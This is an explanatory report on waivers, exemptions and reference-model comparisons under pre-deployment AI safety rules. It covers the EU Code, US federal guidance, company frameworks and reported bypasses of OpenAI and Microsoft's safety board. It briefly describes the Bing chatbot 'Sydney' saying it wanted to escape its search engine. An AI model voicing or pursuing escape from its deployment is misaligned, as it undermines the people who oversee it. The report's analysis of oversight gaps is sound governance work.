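# Waivers and exemptions from pre-deployment AI safety requirements: how far they reach and how they are audited

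## What waivers and exemptions are and what their scope consists of

Before an AI system is sold or used, its developer usually has to complete tests and reviews and put safeguards in place. These are called pre-deployment requirements, and a waiver or an exemption lets the system proceed without meeting one of them. An exemption is a rule that excuses a class of systems or developers, such as pilot projects or small companies. A waiver is a decision that excuses one named system or use.

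Waivers and exemptions also exist outside AI. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) found that US federal law contains about one word that lifts a duty for every five or six that impose one. The subject is newer for AI because developers long had few binding requirements to be exempted from. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) listed safety practices that leading companies followed or researchers were discussing, but mandated none of them. Several of those practices have since become law.

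### What has to happen before release

A capability test gives a model tasks to show what it can do, such as finding and exploiting security holes in software. In red-teaming, testers act as hostile users and try to get past the safeguards. In outside evaluation, people independent of the developer do this work. All of these appear in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign the Code agree to identify and analyse each serious risk before a model reaches the market and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they agree to add safeguards and repeat the process. The Code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for testers to evaluate most risks with most methods. Testers should also have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest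 safeguards.

The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to US federal agencies known as M-25-21, requires an impact assessment for any use of AI in which the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must document the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment and comments on it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign.

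A developer may impose such requirements on itself through a safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what safeguards follow. A customer may write them into a contract, and *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) advises companies to check their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations. A law may also impose requirements or enforce a developer's own rules. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to one million dollars per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, while bills in Congress for mandatory federal testing have not passed.

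Much testing in the United States is still voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that all five major American developers had agreed to give a Commerce Department testing centre access to models before release. The following month the president signed an executive order that, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), set up a voluntary government review window. A developer needs a waiver to skip a voluntary step only if it has promised that step to a customer or in its own framework.

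### Five ways of going ahead without meeting a requirement in full

Waivers and exemptions are similar to three other arrangements, and people often use the names imprecisely. The table gives an example of each; the partial approval example is invented.

| Way of going ahead | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | A rule excuses a whole class | Under the European Commission's Code, a model less capable than one that anyone can download is exempt from the commitment on cybersecurity |
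| Waiver | Someone with authority excuses one named system or use | A federal agency's chief AI officer excuses one application from one required practice |
| Partial approval | A reviewer clears some of a release and not the rest | A company's review board clears a model's text chat and leaves its voice mode undecided |
| Reliance on earlier tests | A developer uses old results in place of new ones | A developer reassessing a model under the Code keeps those parts of its last assessment that still fit |
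| Finding that the rule does not apply | Someone decides that the system falls outside the requirement | An agency official records that a tool in a category presumed "high-impact" does not meet the definition |

Official vocabulary does not match these names. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation from the body that advises US agencies on procedure, uses "waiver" where Congress has expressly allowed an agency to excuse someone and "exemption" where the permission is only implied. Coglianese and colleagues make the same distinction as the table, between categorical relief written into a rule ("carveouts") and case-by-case relief granted afterwards ("dispensations"). They add that the label matters less than the function, which is sensible because some arrangements combine both kinds of relief. For example, M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes as a class, but each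 pilot still needs a certificate from the agency's chief AI officer.

A regulator, or a company's safety team, may also know about a missed requirement and do nothing. Coglianese and colleagues count this as a dispensation in practice, though it gives the developer no written assurance. This report does not count it as a waiver, because it leaves no record whose limits anyone could check.

### The six dimensions of scope

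The scope of a waiver, exemption or approval is everything that it covers. Six questions settle it.

- Version: which build of the system? One product name often hides several. The European Commission's Code recognises that a single model may exist in versions with different fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), different tools or different safeguards. Where the Code compares two models, "model" means one version only.
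- Features and tools: what can the system do besides produce text? The same model becomes a different proposition when it can browse the web, run code or send messages. The Code lists access to additional tools among the changes that can undermine an earlier risk assessment. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, and it is serious enough to undermine the case for release, the developer has to complete a new assessment before releasing the change. The UK government had already suggested in 2023 that new tools or plugins could call for a fresh assessment.
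- Requirement or risk: which test does the decision excuse, or which danger does it concern? A model may be acceptable with regard to chemical weapons and unacceptable with regard to cyberattacks, so an answer about one is no answer about the other. The Code's rule for comparing a new model with an accepted older one works risk by risk for this reason.
- Users and places: who may use the system, in which countries, products or workplaces? A trial among fifty of the company's engineers is a different deployment from a public launch, even if the software is identical. Under M-25-21 a change in the context or purpose of use can count as a "significant modification" on its own.
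- Period: when does the permission start and end? ACUS recommends that agencies state the duration of every waiver or exemption, even when it is indefinite.
- Conditions: what must stay true, or what must the developer do in return? Often the condition is a compensating measure, meaning a safeguard that takes the place of the one waived. A federal pilot keeps its exemption only while it remains limited in scale and duration and, where possible, lets people opt out.

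Some of these will be blank in any real document, and a blank is hard to interpret. The person who granted the waiver may have considered the matter and set no limit, or the question may never have come up.

### The clearance test

A deployment is cleared only if, for every requirement that applies to it, the developer has either met it or can cite a valid waiver or exemption that covers the deployment on all six dimensions.

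A permission is valid if someone with the authority to excuse the requirement granted it on grounds the rules allow, and it has neither expired nor ended early. Of the other routes in the table, a partial approval meets a requirement for the part of the release it covers. Earlier tests meet a requirement if they still fit the system being released, or if a rule accepts them in place of new ones. A finding that a rule does not apply removes that rule from the list of requirements, provided the finding is correct and the facts behind it have not changed.

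Two waivers cannot be combined to cover a configuration that neither covers alone. If one covers version 1 with web browsing and another covers version 2 without it, neither covers version 2 with browsing. A deployment can lose its clearance if it changes in a way that its waiver does not cover, or if it becomes subject to another requirement that nobody has waived.

In a hypothetical case, a software company has built a chatbot that answers questions about orders and deliveries for online shops. Its safety framework requires a red-teaming exercise, an internal review, and a test of whether the system could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The company completes the first two. The head of safety waives the cyber test, reasoning that the chatbot only writes text and cannot run code or open web pages. The waiver covers version 3.1 without tools, for shops in Germany and Austria, from 1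 March to 31 August. As a condition, staff must read a sample of 200 conversations each week. The launch on 1 March is cleared, and staff carry out the weekly reading.

In May the developers give version 3.1 a tool that runs short programs, so that it can calculate delivery dates. Nobody has retrained the model, and the version number, countries, dates and weekly sample all still match the waiver. But the waiver covers a chatbot without tools, so the company has now neither run nor validly waived the cyber test, and the deployment is no longer cleared. This would be true even if the tool turned out to be harmless, because the head of safety had relied on the absence of any such tool and has made no decision about a chatbot that has one.

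Now suppose the company never adds the tool. In June, it revises its framework to require a second test, for harmful manipulation of users, and applies this requirement to every chatbot already on the market. The cyber waiver is still valid, but it covers only what it covered in March, which doesn't include manipulation. The chatbot therefore fails the clearance test until the company runs the manipulation test or someone waives it.

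The test determines only whether someone with authority has made a decision about the system that people are actually using. Passing or failing it does not show whether the system is safe, since a valid waiver can still be foolish.

### Why allow exemptions at all

The usual argument for exempting some cases from a general rule is that the effort of testing should match the risk. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter wrote that they had designed it for some 5 to 15 companies. However, the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in the most demanding category, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years. Without exemptions, requirements meant for the most advanced models would also apply to far less advanced ones.

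A related complaint concerns duplicate testing. Repeating an assessment that still holds takes time and specialist staff and may reveal nothing new, so the Code lets developers keep the parts of an earlier assessment that remain appropriate. It is hard to know whether they do, and the developer, who makes that judgement first, usually wants to launch.

Emergencies are the clearest case for a waiver, because delay can be more dangerous than skipping a requirement. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which issued emergency authorisations for coronavirus tests, treatments and vaccines in 2020. The same can be true of AI, and M-25-21 allows a waiver where meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights.

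Another reason for exemptions is the cost of compliance for small developers. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Cost is a weaker reason than the others where the danger is severe, because what a model can do does not depend on its developer's revenue. The EU Code is more cautious. It lets small signatories report in less detail and ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but it does not exempt them from that evaluation for being small.

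However, an exemption may remove the protection the rule was meant to provide, and nobody may notice for years. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted discharges from ships from its water-pollution requirements. An official later explained that the agency had not thought the area important. For decades afterwards, ships released ballast water into the Great Lakes, bringing in zebra mussels, which clog pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year. Coglianese and colleagues see a general pattern in which the party asking for relief is well organised and gains at once, while the losses come later and fall on people who may never hear of the decision. ACUS is also concerned about fairness between those who get a waiver and those who do not, and advises agencies that keep granting similar waivers to consider rewriting the rule.

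Even a well-judged waiver can mislead, because the person who reads an approval is often not the person who wrote it. The head of safety in the invented case knows that the decision concerned a chatbot without tools. A product manager who adds the tool in May may have only a release checklist with the entry "cyber test: waived", and a shop that buys the chatbot may know only that it went through the company's safety process. M-25-21, issued by the Executive Office of the President, takes such readers into account by defining a significant modification as one that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading to users, overseers or the people affected. The old document can still describe the old system accurately while its readers draw the wrong conclusion about the new one. Outsiders often have even less information. Coglianese and colleagues note that the federal sources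 they searched mostly contain the power to grant dispensations and only rarely the dispensations themselves.

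## When approval of one part of a release is taken for approval of the whole

A short account of a safety decision can mislead even a company's directors. In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that a safety panel had approved several new features of GPT-4, the model it was preparing to release. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved all of the features.

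Two other episodes involve the same panel. Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, gave users in India a version of GPT-4 before the panel had reviewed it. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, has testified that Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had excused a new model from review. The review process failed differently in each of the three cases, though journalists tend to report them together as evidence about Altman's honesty. Altman overstated an approval that existed, Microsoft went ahead without one, and Murati, by her account, was told of an exemption that nobody had granted, so a check that exposes one of these failures can miss the others.

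### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

The panel was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran together. Press accounts also call it the joint safety board or joint safety committee. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the company and could dismiss its chief executive.

Microsoft (2023) described the process to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one went to the safety board for review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would include building it into another product such as a search engine. The review included capability discovery, in which testers try to find out what a model can do. The companies set up the process in 2021, when no law required it, and by 2023 they had used it on several models, including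 GPT-4. Microsoft said the work was based on its own Responsible AI Standard and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing advanced systems.

The mention of downstream deployment seems to mean that a partner's product could need a review even if OpenAI had released nothing. The safety board belonged to both companies, so Microsoft could not treat its reviews as OpenAI's internal rule. But the companies had imposed the process on themselves. If one of them skipped a review, it broke a promise to the other but did not have to report this to a regulator. Microsoft wrote its account for a government that had asked companies for their safety policies, so the account is better evidence of what was supposed to happen than of what did happen.

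### Three features and one approval

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes about the GPT-4 features in *The Optimist*, a book about Altman and OpenAI that the newspaper excerpted in 2025. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, takes the same numbers from the excerpt and adds that Altman made the claim explicitly.

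The New Yorker published its own investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Farrow's summary of the episode. According to that summary, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, but Toner requested documentation and found that the panel had not approved "the most controversial features". The summary doesn't say how many features lacked approval, but it is consistent with Hagey's account, in which the safety board had approved one of three enhancements.

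If, as Farrow says, the missing approvals were for the most controversial features, then the claim was true only of the feature that needed review least, and "one out of three" understates the error.

It is less clear whether the safety board had refused the other two features or had not yet reached a decision, since "not approved" fits both. The difference matters for judging Altman, because reporting a refusal as an approval is worse than announcing a decision early, but the features were not cleared in either case. The complaint is about what the directors were told, and these accounts do not establish that OpenAI went on to release the two features without a review.

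The directors had few other ways of finding out. In Hagey's account, as thezvi relays it, Altman did not tell them about ChatGPT before its launch either. If directors learn about releases mainly from the chief executive, a mistake in the chief executive's summary will mislead them too.

### How an approval widens as people repeat it

An approval can come to cover too much because the product changes after the review, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. It can also widen while the product stays the same, as people describe the approval to one another. Suppose a company's safety panel has three features of a new model to review: reading images, sending email and remembering past conversations. The panel approves image reading, asks for more tests of email, and runs out of time before it gets to memory.

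1. The product manager writes to a colleague that the panel was happy with images and had questions about the rest. This is roughly right, but it no longer separates the feature that needs more tests from the one the panel never discussed.
2. The colleague tells the head of product that all three features were on the agenda and the meeting went well. Both statements are true, and the questions have disappeared.
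3. The head of product reports to the chief executive that the panel has approved the features.
4. The chief executive tells the directors that the new model has passed its safety review. The approval now seems to cover the whole model, including parts that nobody submitted.

This can happen without anyone in the chain lying. Each person shortens the message for someone busier and drops the limits first, because they take longest to explain. A mistake that made the approval sound too narrow would probably be corrected sooner. If the head of product had wrongly heard that the panel rejected images, the engineers working on images would have complained and somebody would have looked up the decision. An approval that sounds too broad doesn't delay anyone's work, so no one has a reason to check it.

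The chain is hypothetical, and Farrow suggests a more personal explanation for what happened at OpenAI. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that Altman tends to tell different groups things that may conflict, so that each group feels Altman shares its concerns. If so, directors who worried about safety would probably have heard that the safety review had gone well. The directors would find it hard to tell the two explanations apart, because they would hear the same confident assurance either way.

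Toner's request worked without settling which explanation was right. It sought evidence of the decision itself, so Toner didn't have to rely on people who had repeated the claim. It also let Toner check the approval of each of the three features separately. Asking about all three was important because only one had been approved. A director who checked one feature at random would have had a one-in-three chance of picking the approved one and being falsely reassured. Checking any two would have exposed the problem. The request needed no technical skill, and a director can ask to see an approval without suggesting that anyone has misdescribed it.

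A request like this can only test a claim that somebody has made, so it would not have uncovered the release in India, where the directors did not know there was anything to approve.

### The release in India

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises Farrow and Marantz's finding that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine in 2022 without users' knowledge. India was the first country where the public used the model. The test bypassed the joint safety board, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance even though OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

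In Hagey's version, as thezvi relays it, Altman bears more of the responsibility because he allowed Microsoft to launch the test without the safety board's approval and then did not tell the directors about the breach. The two versions can both be true, since people at OpenAI may have advised against the test while Altman chose not to stop it. If OpenAI objected and Microsoft overruled it, the safety board had no power over a partner that already had the model. If Altman let the test go ahead, the chief executive of one company set aside a joint rule alone. In either case, not telling the directors was a further failure, because Altman could have reported the breach even if OpenAI could not have prevented it.

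The public learned about the test slowly. In February 2023, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the new Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) reported later that month that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months earlier. In March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4 for the past five weeks (Fortune, 2023). That statement referred to the new Bing preview, which opened in early February, so anyone who took it for the full history of GPT-4 in public would have missed the test in India the year before.

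Capability discovery in a 2022 review might have found some of the behaviour that later unsettled users, but there is no good reason to assume that the review would have prevented it. Microsoft says that the safety board did review GPT-4 at some point, and the February preview still behaved strangely. The blogger thezvi takes the skipped review very seriously, arguing that Sydney's conversations ended up in the data used to train later models and may have affected them permanently. That is possible, but the best-known conversation came from the February preview, and little of the effect can be attributed to the Indian test alone.

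Calling the release a test does not excuse it either. Even under the US government's exemption for pilots, people should be able to opt out where possible, and the Indian users could hardly opt out of something they didn't know about. No source describes an exemption for tests in the safety board's rules. Microsoft describes review before a first release or downstream deployment, and a model answering the public's questions through Bing looks like at least one of those.

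Even if OpenAI had kept an accurate list of approvals, someone would have had to compare it with a list of the places where GPT-4 was actually running to notice that India was missing. Microsoft controlled Bing and was in the best position to make that second list. OpenAI could have made access to new models conditional on a completed review, so that skipping a review would at least have been a breach of contract.

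### The legal clearance that the lawyer did not confirm

Murati gave her account in sworn testimony for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, filed in 2024 against Altman and the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The court played a video of the testimony at the trial in May 2026. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered no.

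Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. These reports of the testimony describe the model only as new. Hagey's excerpt, which almost certainly describes the same episode, identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In that account, too, the head lawyer denied saying the model could skip the review.

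The agreement between Hagey and the testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because both probably rely on Murati. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then a director, had collected dozens of examples of what he considered Altman's dishonesty, and thezvi notes that screenshots from Murati supported most of them. Sutskever's collection does show that the complaint is older than the lawsuit. Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, but she still worked at OpenAI when Sutskever compiled the examples, and she testified under threat of perjury.

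Her words allow more than one explanation. Kwon may have said something qualified, perhaps that a review was not needed under certain conditions, and Altman may have passed on only the part that suited him, or Altman may have invented the clearance. Murati evidently did not believe him, but two conflicting accounts of a conversation cannot by themselves establish what was said. Toner could check the claim against documents, while Murati had only Kwon's word against Altman's. A dated note from Kwon naming the model and giving the reason would have settled the matter in minutes.

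The lawyers also probably could not have excused the model. Lawyers can advise on whether a rule applies, but that does not give them the power to waive it. If the safety board's trigger was a capability threshold, whether the review was required depended on what GPT-4 Turbo could do, which is for the people who test models to determine. In that case, a legal opinion would have justified skipping the review only if it relied on their results.

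A claim like this one is effective because it relies on someone else's authority. An engineer who hears that the lawyers have agreed will usually stop asking, because she cannot judge the law herself and the lawyers are not there to question. Murati was senior enough to go straight to the general counsel, but someone two levels below her might have started preparing the launch.

None of this means that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Even thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, calls the decision to skip the review "not crazy" and objects instead to the false statement about the lawyers. Murati also complained about honesty, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her as worried that Altman was telling one person one thing and another person the opposite. Still, anyone who wants to skip a review because the risk is low should make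 that case to the reviewers. If Murati had accepted what she was told, the reviewers would not have had the chance to disagree.

### The replies and the verdict

Altman has responded more to the general charge than to the particular ones. Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman admitted to some past problems of this kind, attributed them to being a people pleaser, and said he had changed. Farrow and Marantz, who also interviewed many of Altman's defenders, found a long accumulation of smaller incidents rather than a single piece of evidence that explained why the directors dismissed him in November 2023, days before he returned. Among them were allegations that he had deceived directors and executives about safety testing requirements.

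Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by arguing that Musk, who owns the competing developer xAI, was mainly trying to damage a rival. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both points may be correct, and they are a reason to be careful with how Musk's lawyers presented the evidence, but they do not bear on whether the safety board had approved three features or one.

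The court did not decide that question either. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers early on that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. The claim before the jury was that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Fortune (2026) lists Toner among the witnesses, but Musk's lawyers used her testimony, along with that of Murati and Sutskever, to attack Altman's credibility.

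On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Fortune (2026) noted that they did not rule on the merits. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested. "OpenAI won" is a fair summary of the result, but someone who hears only that might conclude that the jury had disbelieved Murati, when it had ruled only on the deadline.

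## When tests of an earlier model are used to clear a new one

A developer can have complete and honest test results for one model and rely on them to release another. This is often reasonable, because many new models are lightly altered versions of older ones. But it is hard to decide how much a model can change before the old results no longer apply.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a developer skip certain duties for a new model that compares well with an older, accepted one (Appendix 2). It calls the older model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own rules about when a changed model needs new tests, and in February 2026 critics asked whether Google had followed its rule.

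### How the EU comparison works

The Code addresses systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Every company that signs must consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk.

An older model can serve as the safe reference model for a risk if it meets three conditions:

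- It came onto the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received the report on it.
- The developer of the new model knows enough about the older one's design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

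The Code assumes that developers know their own models well enough. To use another company's model, a developer needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). In practice, this means a developer can't use a rival's closed model.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk on three further conditions:

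- After working through how the risk could lead to harm, the developer foresees no scenario materially different from those for the reference model.
- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are quick standard tests, are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

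The condition on scores allows a developer to disregard a minor increase in capability if it leads to no material increase in risk. But the developer must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement errors or gaps in what it knows about the reference model. The Commission puts no number on "negligible", "minor" or "sufficiently wide". The sensible way to combine these rules is to rely less on a near tie between the two models' scores when the benchmark is noisier.

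A reference model can also lose its status, for example after a serious incident. The developer of the newer model then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped. That is a long time for a model that has lost its main evidence, but other duties still apply. A developer may not keep a model on the market if its risks are unacceptable, and an incident involving a reference model is one of the listed reasons for revising the newer model's report. The six months matter more when the problem is a faulty test. If the reference model's old results turn out to be unreliable, but nobody has evidence that the newer model is dangerous, the newer model could stay on the market for half a year before an outside evaluator looks at it.

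### Which duties fall away

The status mostly removes outside scrutiny and publication.

| Duty | When the developer is excused |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model before release | The model passes for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | The model passes for the risk in question |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months on its most capable models | The model passes for every identified risk |
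| Publish a summary of the report on the model | The model is "similarly safe or safer" |
| Publish a summary of the safety framework | All the developer's models are "similarly safe or safer" |

The last two entries have a gap because a model has this status only for a particular risk, and the clause on publication does not specify how many risks the model must pass. The clause on six-monthly reports does, so the omission is probably an oversight. The European Commission asks signatories to interpret the text in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that basis, a developer should publish unless the model passes for every risk, but a company that preferred not to publish could still argue that the model need not pass for all of them.

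The developer must still identify the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, put safeguards in place and report serious incidents. The full requirements apply to any risk for which the model fails the comparison. The developer must also send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. The report must justify the choice of reference model, show that the new model meets each condition and explain why no outside evaluator took part.

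It is less clear how far developers may cut back their own tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lets a hypothetical developer run "lighter-touch evaluations" for a similar model. But METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code, and none of the clauses the table is based on excuses a developer from evaluating its own model. The Code lets a developer keep parts of an earlier assessment only if that assessment was of the same model. A developer could appeal to the general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, which may justify a shorter test but is a weak basis for skipping one.

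### A model that passes for one risk and fails for another

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and now wants to release a smaller, cheaper one. It runs two benchmarks for each of two risks. When it repeats a benchmark on the same model, the score varies by about one point in either direction. All the figures are invented.

| Risk | Benchmark | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
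| CBRN | Planning biology experiments | 62 | 58 |
| CBRN | Answering chemistry questions | 70 | 70.5 |
| Cyberattacks | Finding flaws in short programs | 41 | 30 |
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into a practice network in many steps | 18 | 29 |

For CBRN, the new model is clearly weaker in biology and practically level in chemistry, where its half-point rise is smaller than the measurement error. Both chemistry scores could be off by a point, so the true rise could be as large as 2.5 points. Because of the safety margin, the company must either explain why a rise of 2.5 points would not matter or repeat the benchmark until the error shrinks. If it does either, foresees no new scenario and keeps the same safeguards, the model passes for CBRN.

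The new model fails for cyberattacks because the Code requires *all* the scores to be equal or lower, and it scores 11 points higher on the long break-in exercise. That difference is too large to be measurement error and would be hard to call minor. Both models have the same average score, 29.5, but the average doesn't show that the new model seems to have become worse at spotting individual flaws and better at carrying out an attack from start to finish.

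The company therefore has to bring in outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for CBRN. It still needs separate comparisons for loss of control and manipulation. If a colleague later calls the model "similarly safe" without naming a risk, the claim will also cover cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, for which nobody has established it.

The CBRN result could also change without any change in the scores. If the company gave the new model a tool for ordering laboratory supplies, it would have to decide whether this created a new scenario, and the chemistry benchmark would not help with that decision.

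### Can small increases add up?

A developer that releases models often might never make a large change from one release to the next. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 40 on a cyber benchmark, and each new release scores two points more than the one before. The company treats a rise of up to two points as negligible, and its safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 50. If the company compares each release with its predecessor, it can clear all of them on the original model's tests, and the fifth new release reaches 50 although no outside evaluator has tested the series for cyberattack capability since the original. If it compares each release with the original, the second new release scores 44 and can't be cleared on those tests.

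So it matters whether the first release can become the reference model for the second. A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment unless it predates the Code, and the European Commission's text is not entirely clear about what "completed" means. Every model must go through the full process before it reaches the market, with no general exception for similarly safe models. A developer could therefore argue that the first release completed the process in the form the rules required for that model.

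The wording better supports the opposite view. When a reference model loses its status, the developer must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for the model that relied on it. A model with parts still outstanding has not completed the process, so it cannot be a reference model for that risk. Under this interpretation, a developer must always compare a new model with one that was fully assessed or that predates the Code, and all the releases that rely on that model can together add only one negligible increase in risk. Stating this explicitly in the Code would remove the doubt.

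If the AI Office accepted the looser interpretation, some protection would remain. A developer must still judge each model against fixed risk tiers, so the fifth release would trigger the stronger safeguards if the company's own tests were good enough to detect the added risk. A developer that knew its models had changed a lot over several releases would also have reasonable grounds to doubt that the risk was unchanged. But a model that passes for every risk is exempt from the six-monthly report, which would otherwise catch gradual change because it is due however small each change is.

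The same problem can arise without a new release, when a developer keeps updating a model that is already on the market. Extra training, more computing power per answer or new tools can each require a fresh assessment. The developer should consider small updates together and check whether the original case for release still holds. If it checks only whether each update is material on its own, it could make ten small updates without a new assessment, even if their combined effect is material.

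### Models that were on the market before the Code

A model that came onto the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference model without having completed the Code's assessment. No model could have completed an assessment under rules that did not yet exist, so without this exception developers would have had nothing to compare their first new models with.

But the clause accepts some models whose original testing is uncertain. The drafting chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, complained that Gemini 2.5 and a product built on o3 had come out well before their system cards, which report a model's tests. Campos could not tell whether Google had released Gemini 2.5 before running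 the tests or had only been slow to publish the results.

A developer cannot use an earlier model to clear a new one if it has reasonable grounds to think the earlier model's risks are unacceptable. But it may lack such grounds only because nobody looked hard for them. The new model's safeguards must also match the earlier model's. According to METR, Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because the model might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk. A new model with the same biology scores but weaker protections would fail the comparison.

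The clause matters less for the most advanced models as time passes. A new model cannot score materially higher than its reference model, so a reference model from mid-2025 can only support the release of models at about that level. By late 2026, models at that level are mostly small or cheap. This would change if a developer were allowed to chain its comparisons, because it could then start from a model that never had a full assessment and move up in small steps.

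### When the companies test again

The main American developers signed the Code, except Meta, which had not signed by August 2025. They also apply their own frameworks worldwide, and these differ in what prompts a new assessment and which earlier model is the baseline.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model first reaches outside users, although Google may waive this for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. To check for this, after each round of further training Google compares the model's checkpoints, or saved copies, with the last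 checkpoint that had a full assessment.

That baseline largely solves the problem of small increases, because ten small improvements since the last full assessment count as one large one if Google looks at the total. But Google decides for itself whether the total is material. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, welcomes the clearer account of when Google reassesses a model but finds that outside accountability is still limited. The framework doesn't establish who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

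Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies more on a regular schedule. Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its publicly available models every three to six months, rather than with each release. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For models used only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that one could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

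Anthropic's baseline for comparison can move with every release, because an analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis. A series of slightly better models might therefore never trigger the extra analysis. The regular report makes this less of a problem, since it must cover the latest model however small the improvement over the previous one. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group and has to justify each grouping. These rules mainly govern when Anthropic publishes its reasoning, and a model can be on sale for months before the next report.

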